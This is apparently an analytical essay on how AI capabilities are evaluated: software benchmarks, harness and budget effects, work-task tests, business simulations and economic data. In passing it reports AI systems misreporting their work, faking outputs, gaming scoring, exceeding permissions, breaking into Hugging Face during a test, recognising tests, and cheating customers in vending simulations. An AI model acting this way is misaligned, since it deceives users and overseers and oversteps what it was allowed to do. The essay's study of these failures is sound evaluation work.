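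Press accounts of the first task conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements could both be true if METR's bar is lower than "useful to METR". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar, but this contradicts METR's quoted rating, which is better evidence.

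On either account, the models are much weaker at designing evaluations than their week-long horizon on software would suggest. They improved within a year, but the rate is unknown because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no units. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Work that needs a team

Albanie asks how to score work that takes a team. The question used to be remote, but the trend toward longer tasks leads directly to it, because one person rarely does all the work on a project that takes thousands of hours.

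METR defines a task as one coherent piece of work that nobody can easily split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Debugging a complicated system is a single long task, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

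A team's project is somewhere between the two. Suppose ten people take a month to build a product. That is 167 working hours by the calendar and 1,670 hours of total work, a difference of 3.3 doublings. An AI that can build the product would be on the 3.6-month trend by the first measure and a year ahead of it by the second. Neither measure is obviously right. Counting total hours treats work that could be done in parallel as if it had to be done in sequence. Counting calendar time ignores most of the work, and it would make the same project look shorter if a richer company put more people on it.

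Some projects can't be measured by how long they would take one person, because no one has all the necessary skills. A chip designer may be unable to write the software that runs on the chip, however long they have. Teams also spend hours on meetings and handovers that someone working alone wouldn't need. A single AI system with all the skills might not need them either, in which case the team's total time would overstate how hard the project is for the AI.

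Early examples suggest that the problem already exists. Cotra points to AI agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a processor) by early 2026. Either job would take one person weeks or months, far longer than the measured horizon at the time of about 12 hours, though the results had flaws. These jobs have unusually precise specifications, which probably helped a great deal. They also divide fairly well into parts, so an AI developer can put many agents to work on them at once.

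Timing people on such projects would be almost prohibitively expensive. At $100 an hour, one attempt at the ten-person project would cost $167,000, and METR would need several successful attempts to replace a single estimate with a measurement. Records of how long companies took to do similar work would be much cheaper, but each describes one team that knew its own code and changed its plans along the way. Using these records would therefore reintroduce the differences between contractors and maintainers on a larger scale. Evaluators could at least publish two numbers for every large task: the total hours of work and the shortest time in which any number of people could finish it. The difference would show how much of an AI's apparent horizon comes from working in parallel.

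## Who can mark the work, and what does a score depend on?

Every way of testing AI depends on someone being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. That gets harder as the work gets more varied, because marking schemes miss unforeseen correct answers and experts are scarce. Wrong answers can also be persuasive. Albanie describes a model that wrote in a code comment that it had chosen a method "after empirical testing", although it had run no tests.

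More compute makes answers cheaper to produce, but doesn't usually make them cheaper to mark. Evaluators have four main options:

| Way of marking | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Very little per answer, once someone has written the tests | Rejecting correct work or passing incomplete work |
| Expert review | A skilled person's time for every answer | Experts disagreeing with one another |
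| AI judges | Some compute per answer | Favouring answers for their length, order or presentation |
| Formal proof checking | Hours of compute for a very large proof, plus the work of writing it in a formal language | Proving a statement that differs from the one people meant |

### Tests, experts and AI judges

The best evidence on marking comes from software. SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are benchmarks built from real problems in software projects. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), which is marked correct if it passes hidden tests.

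OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. Based on both reviews, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so they would fail a correct patch that did things differently. Others checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass.

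These faults cast doubt on the highest scores. The engineers judged that tests that checked too little were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. That leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that tend to reject correct work. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 75%, but the best models reached 80.3%. They must have passed some tests that required details the task didn't state, perhaps because they had seen the original solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding design faults and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

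A patch can also pass sound tests and still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models probably do better.

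The maintainers' decisions were noisy too. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. They mostly disagreed about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches as often as human ones. It reduces the average gap between test scores and approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24.

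A constant gap between test scores and approval rates would do little harm to a forecast, but a growing one would make progress look faster than it is. Approval rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not statistically significant if METR includes only models that were the best available at release.

AI judges are supposed to use compute to provide something like an expert's opinion. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested several in 2023 by asking them which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Two weaker models nearly always preferred an answer that the researchers had padded by repeating its points in other words. Today's judges are probably better, and evaluators can reduce the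 effect of order by asking in both orders.

In OpenAI's more recent audit, the agents named tests that checked too little as the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks, less than half the engineers' figure. The agents seem to have been worse than the engineers at noticing when tests would pass incomplete work, a fault that makes AI models look better than they are.

A model that has learned what AI judges like is harder to correct for. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but one would expect this behavior if a developer used AI judges to assign rewards in RL.

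### Checking mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do nearly all the marking. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it all.

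Computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in less than a day, according to a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By evening, all 175,187 modules had compiled, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether each step is valid, had accepted every one. A separately written kernel checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

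The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and the communities answered yes to all of them:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
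4. Is the proof valid?

Only the first question depends mainly on human judgement, and experts had already answered it. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released his proof. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that he therefore couldn't word the statement to suit his proof. It also notes that nobody had yet understood the proof. Formal checking shows that a result is true, but someone still has to work out why it is true and which of the proof's ideas are useful elsewhere.

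OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 left much more of the marking to people. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, offering solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Buzzard's blog, about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, so roughly 400 did not. A mathematician who took a week to check each of those would need about eight years. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Even a manuscript with proof code may need an expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, since most open problems are much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis and may have no vetted statement in Mathlib.

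Formal checking is the only kind of marking that scales with compute almost as easily as the work being marked. But it requires an exact definition of success, which a poem, a legal opinion or a business plan doesn't have.

### The same model at 17% and 98%

Even when the work is marked correctly, the score depends on the setup and the budget as well as the model. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people needed.

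In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

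ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports results from both kinds of setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning:

| Reasoning level | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
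| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted setup adds 80 points at the low reasoning level and 36 at the maximum, so its effect depends on how much the model reasons. Surprisingly, the maximum reasoning level cost the least in both setups, presumably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning level needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of game levels.

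GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The choice of setup also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup with 79%, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, presumably both on adapted setups.

That list puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95% without saying that the setups differed. A reader would think that OpenAI's models had improved that much in two months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also opened with the 99.9% score without mentioning the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. On that standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still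 remarkable.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AI with general intelligence should solve the games without special help. OpenAI replies that its own settings match how people use its models. OpenAI has the better argument for judging what a model can do in practice, because few customers would erase a model's reasoning after every step. A common setup is still useful for comparing companies, but it is not neutral if it withholds a kind of memory that some models learned to rely on in training.

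Budgets cause similar problems, because extra inference compute raises performance on many tasks. A single score doesn't show whether the model reached its limit or the evaluator stopped paying for compute. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost, with a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels. If the line is still rising at the highest cost tested, more compute would probably have raised the score, whereas a flat line means the model needs a better method or setup.

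Curves also distinguish models that reach the same best score at very different prices. On most of the charts that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2, Anthropic's best models had similar top scores to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a far lower cost. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI chose those charts. He adds that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis only at the model's maximum setting, and ties with its rivals one setting lower.

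The expensive end of a curve may be the most useful part for forecasters. If the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then what a model can do today for $1,000 should cost $100 to $200 in a year. A single score at today's ordinary budget would not show what the model can do for $1,000.

### Leaks, loopholes and test recognition

A model may score well because it has seen the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that the originals had leaked into their training data. To limit this, the ARC Prize organisers report the best scores only on tasks they do not publish (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

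Secrecy does not prevent a slower kind of contamination. When developers keep the methods that raise their scores on a popular benchmark and drop the rest, their methods gradually become specialised for it. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

Models can also earn marks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. RL encourages this whenever a loophole earns the same reward as doing the task. More capable models are likely to find more loopholes, so the problem may get worse. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

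OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may well be a real improvement, but a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would get the same result. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could.

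A model's ability to recognise a test is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, since a model can't solve a hard problem merely by knowing it is being tested. But it could do badly on purpose, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

A score may be free of leaks and loopholes and still not mean what people take it to mean. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts as reviewers. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness somewhere. The review makes eight recommendations:

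| Recommendation | What the review found or advises |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | 78.2% gave a definition, but almost half of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that | 21.1% required structured answers, such as a data format, which can be hard in itself |
| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only data that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks |
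| Prepare for leaks | Check for leaked items and keep some tasks secret |
| Use statistics to compare models | Only 16.0% did |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether models fail for lack of the ability being tested or for some other reason |
| Justify the test's validity | 53.4% offered evidence |

The lack of statistics is perhaps the least excusable weakness, because it is easy to fix. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Another model that scores 75% might be no better, but a leaderboard would rank it higher.

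Unrepresentative tasks are harder to notice. The AIME mathematics exam does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score is therefore weak evidence of ability on problems with awkward numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review has its own measurement problems. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers used an AI model for early screening of papers, and its choices matched people's well but not perfectly. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

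A standard way to check a test's validity is to see whether its results correlate with those of similar tests and not with those of unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. The second part of the check is difficult for AI because newer models do better on nearly every benchmark, so even unrelated benchmarks correlate. Comparing models with the same overall ability but different strengths would give better evidence. If two models have equal ECI scores and a programming test gives a higher score to the one that programs better, general ability can't explain the difference.

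## How can economic usefulness be measured?

Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed contained complete pieces of real work, but some newer tests consist almost entirely of it. In some, experts compare an AI's finished work with a professional's. In others, the AI attempts a project that a client once paid a freelancer to do, or runs a business and tries to make money. The same models look much more valuable on some of these tests than on others.

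### Comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product (GDP), covers 44 well-paid occupations in which people do most of the work on a computer. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

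For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, at 47.6%. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Some could probably guess which work came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

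Good formatting may account for part of the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that models did much worse against people on plain text, but most of the tasks called for PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its layouts and calculations, its win rate rose by five points. Clients care about layout, so rewarding it isn't simply a flaw in the test, but a neat spreadsheet can still contain a bad analysis.

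OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 as of April 2026. These appear to be the latest published comparisons with professionals. OpenAI left GDPval out of its GPT-6 Astra launch in September. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) calls this odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI instead reported results on other work tests, including AutomationBench, which simulates business software. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

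Artificial Analysis still runs newer models on GDPval's tasks, but it compares them with each other. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 an Elo rating of 1866 and Claude Fable 5.2 a rating of 1830. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 36-point lead means that Opus 5.5 should win 55% of comparisons. The margins of error are almost as large as that lead. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of three AI models judges the comparisons. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but they don't show how either model would do against a professional.

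### Repeating paid projects

For *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers, most of them on the platform Upwork. The index has 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. On average, each project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

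| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

With so few projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 11% to 20%. The table also does not include the later models GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which would presumably do better.

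Part of the rise came from a better test setup. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the July setup, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their work before they submitted it. The better setup can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had an improved setup and still scored only about 4%.

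An automation rate is not the same as a saving. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that every time, each accepted project would cost

$150 / 0.158 = about $950,

which is more than the average freelancer charged. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the real figure is lower, but it leaves out the time a client would spend finding the one acceptable result in six. Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings, which they call autoflation, counts the AI's cost only on projects where it succeeds. It therefore assumes that the client knows in advance which projects to give it.

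The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match people's verdicts on older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. Catching this required opening the 3D model and checking its geometry. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, which is some reassurance about Artificial Analysis's rankings.

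### Why 85% on one test and 6% on the other?

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but passed only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). RLI projects take people four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length does not seem to explain the gap, because success within the RLI did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's time horizon can't be applied to the RLI for the same reason, since it relies on success falling as tasks get longer.

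The kind of work tested matters more. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the work produced is mostly text and office files, which language models handle well. RLI contains a lot of design, video and 3D modelling because evaluators had to be able to judge its projects by looking or listening. It leaves out back-end programming, and including it would probably have raised the scores. Neither test is a fair sample of computer work, since GDPval is biased towards tasks that language models do well and RLI is biased away from them.

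The pass marks differ too. On GDPval an AI can win with a flawed document if the professional's is worse, whereas on the RLI a client also has to find the work acceptable. GDPval tasks also come with all the necessary information. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, which hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and law and take only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The messy files explain only part of the difference, because APEX-Agents also has a stricter marking scheme and its makers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI.

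AI agents still score low on strict tests of office work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, they search a client's tax records for problems the client may have missed. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing on 10.8% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed on 4.8%. An accountant might find many of the failed attempts useful as drafts, but couldn't send them to a client unchecked.

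### Putting an AI in charge of a business

An AI that runs a business can be scored by the money it makes, so nobody has to judge its work. Andon Labs, which builds tests of autonomous AI, began with a simulated vending machine. The AI orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ran the machine well. But in its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, emailed nonexistent executives about a "critical system failure", and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model complained by email.

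Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder successor to Vending-Bench, which adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. A model's score is the money it has left after running a simulated vending machine business for a year, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that early in 2026, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 that summer. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for a machine without rivals, while reports describe Opus 5's run as competitive.

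The winning models also cheated. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers. A real owner would face complaints and perhaps lawsuits for such conduct, but the simulation counts only the balance. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more useful manager.

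Unlike the other simulations, *AutoVend* (2026) compares AI agents with a cheap alternative, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules for ordering stock. An agent manages a network of machines and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five AI agents did worse than the program. A company deciding whether to use AI would want to know this comparison more than the final balance.

Trials with real customers have gone worse than the simulations. An AI that ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The reporters had set out to manipulate it, which few ordinary customers would do. A shop that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic lost money at first and later did better. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that a newer model, new instructions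 and new tools arrived together, so nobody knows which of them helped.

Andon Labs has also put an AI called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written. A reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the shop was losing money fast.

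The latest trial used the best models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Some businesses did find customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one that sold printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

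This shows very little about whether AI can run a company. Most businesses started by people would also be losing money after three days, and Andon Labs had no human entrants for comparison. The ranking also rewards caution so strongly that a model that did nothing would have won. A trial lasting a year, with people given the same money and rules, would be much more informative.

### What would a high score do to output?

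Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each. If AI does nine of them instantly and a person does the last at the old speed, the job takes one hour instead of ten, so output rises at most tenfold. If AI does five, output at most doubles. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the working time,

maximum output = 1 / (1 − a) times the old output.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It is also why tasks that AI can't do slow growth so much in models like Davidson's. Checking lowers the limit further. If people spend a tenth of the time they saved on checking the AI's work, the results are:

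| Share of the work AI does | Output without checking | Output with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

With checking, output can never rise more than tenfold, even if AI does everything else.

Benchmark scores can be turned into rough time savings in a similar way. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the AI first, reviews the result, and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. If the review takes an hour and the AI's own time costs nothing, the expected time is

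1 hour + (chance of failure × usual time).

| Test and model | Usual time | Success rate | Time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 | 7 hours | 47.6% | 4.7 hours | 1.5 times |
| GDPval, GPT-5.5 | 7 hours | 84.9% | 2.1 hours | 3.4 times |
| RLI, Claude Fable 5 | 28.9 hours | 15.8% | 25.3 hours | 1.1 times |

These figures overstate AI's performance because reviewers miss some mistakes. They also leave out the common practice of fixing an AI's draft instead of starting again. If tasks like GDPval's fill half of someone's week, a 3.4-fold speed-up on them raises that person's total output by about 55%. That would be an enormous change for an economy, but much less than replacing 85% of the workforce, which is how a careless reader might interpret the score.

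### What has happened in the economy so far?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they pay for it. GDP and productivity figures leave out that kind of benefit, so they understate how much AI has benefited people.

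The measured effects on work are smaller than the benchmarks suggest. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues reported three field experiments, involving almost 5,000 developers, in which companies gave an early coding assistant to a randomly chosen group. Those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records. Users said AI saved them about 3% of their time, and the records showed no clear effect on pay or hours. The models in both studies were much weaker than today's.

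Anthropic has used usage data to estimate how much AI could raise productivity. In November 2025 it had Claude judge how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and found an average time saving of 80%. If these savings spread across the economy over ten years, they would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Two months later, Anthropic lowered the estimate to about one point after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. The original estimate also left out the time people spend checking and fixing answers outside the conversation.

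Company and national figures show little effect from AI so far. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published in early 2026 by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3% in 2025, which is within the normal range. AI's effect on job cuts is a little more visible. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first half of 2026. But American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, and companies may blame AI for cuts they made because of poor sales.

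### Why is the effect so small?

Slow adoption explains a good deal. The executives in that survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If someone with a 40-hour week gets 3.4 times as much done in those hours, as the GDPval estimate implies, they produce in a week what used to take 43.6 hours (38.5 + 5.1), a rise of only 9%. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to reorganise around them. If slow adoption is the main reason, productivity will rise as people use AI more, even if the models stop improving.

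Slow adoption can't explain the failures of the AI-run shops, though, because the AI was in charge from the start. Unreliability seems a more likely cause. An AI manager that forgets its own staff policy needs supervision, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. A model can do well on average and still be hard to use if nobody can tell which of its answers are wrong.

Missing context is harder to separate from unreliability. Employees know which customers are difficult and which spreadsheets are out of date, and much of this knowledge is not written down. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions left out some context. If context is the main obstacle, companies could remove much of it by giving AI access to their files and messages, without waiting for better models.

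The benchmarks may also have overstated the potential gains. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge, and the RLI leaves out projects that need contact with the client. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on such tests would mainly move people from doing work to delegating and checking it, as has already happened in programming. This seems right for GDPval, but the RLI's low scores show that a test limited to self-contained tasks can still be very hard.

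For the economy as a whole, slow adoption is probably the largest cause so far, since 1.5 hours a week can't change much. For people who already use AI all day, reliability and context matter more. The gains may also arrive gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks and found broad, steady improvement with few sudden jumps. If that pattern holds, national statistics may take years to show a clear break, because a small yearly gain from AI is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

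## Can skill in diplomacy and negotiation be measured?

Albanie lists diplomacy among the subjects evaluators must now cover, but diplomacy has no measure of success like a business's bank balance. Its results depend on what other governments do and can take years to appear. There is no answer key, and people disagree about what a good result is. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had all of these problems. Supporters pointed to its limits on uranium enrichment, while critics thought the limits would expire too soon. The United States withdrew in 2018 under a different president, so nobody knows how the original deal would have ended. Anyone grading the negotiators would have to decide whether to count the withdrawal against them.

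Researchers have therefore tested AI on tasks that are easier to score: a board game, multiple-choice questions, simulated crises, and conversations in which one side tries to change the other's mind.

### The board game

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and no promise is binding. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Players rarely reach 18 without forming alliances and betraying some of their allies.

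Meta's CICERO (2022) combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained on human games, with a separate planning system. Meta entered it anonymously in 40 online league games of Diplomacy, where it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. These results may not measure diplomatic skill, however. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis which found that CICERO won mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

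Duffy and colleagues built a harness that turns the board into text, so that any language model can play without special training. To compare models, they had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model, stopping in 1925 at the latest. The score was

last year alive + supply centres held + years left until 1925 if the model won.

A model that survives to 1925 with ten centres gets 25 + 10 = 35, with years counted from 1900. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, and the small model Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4.

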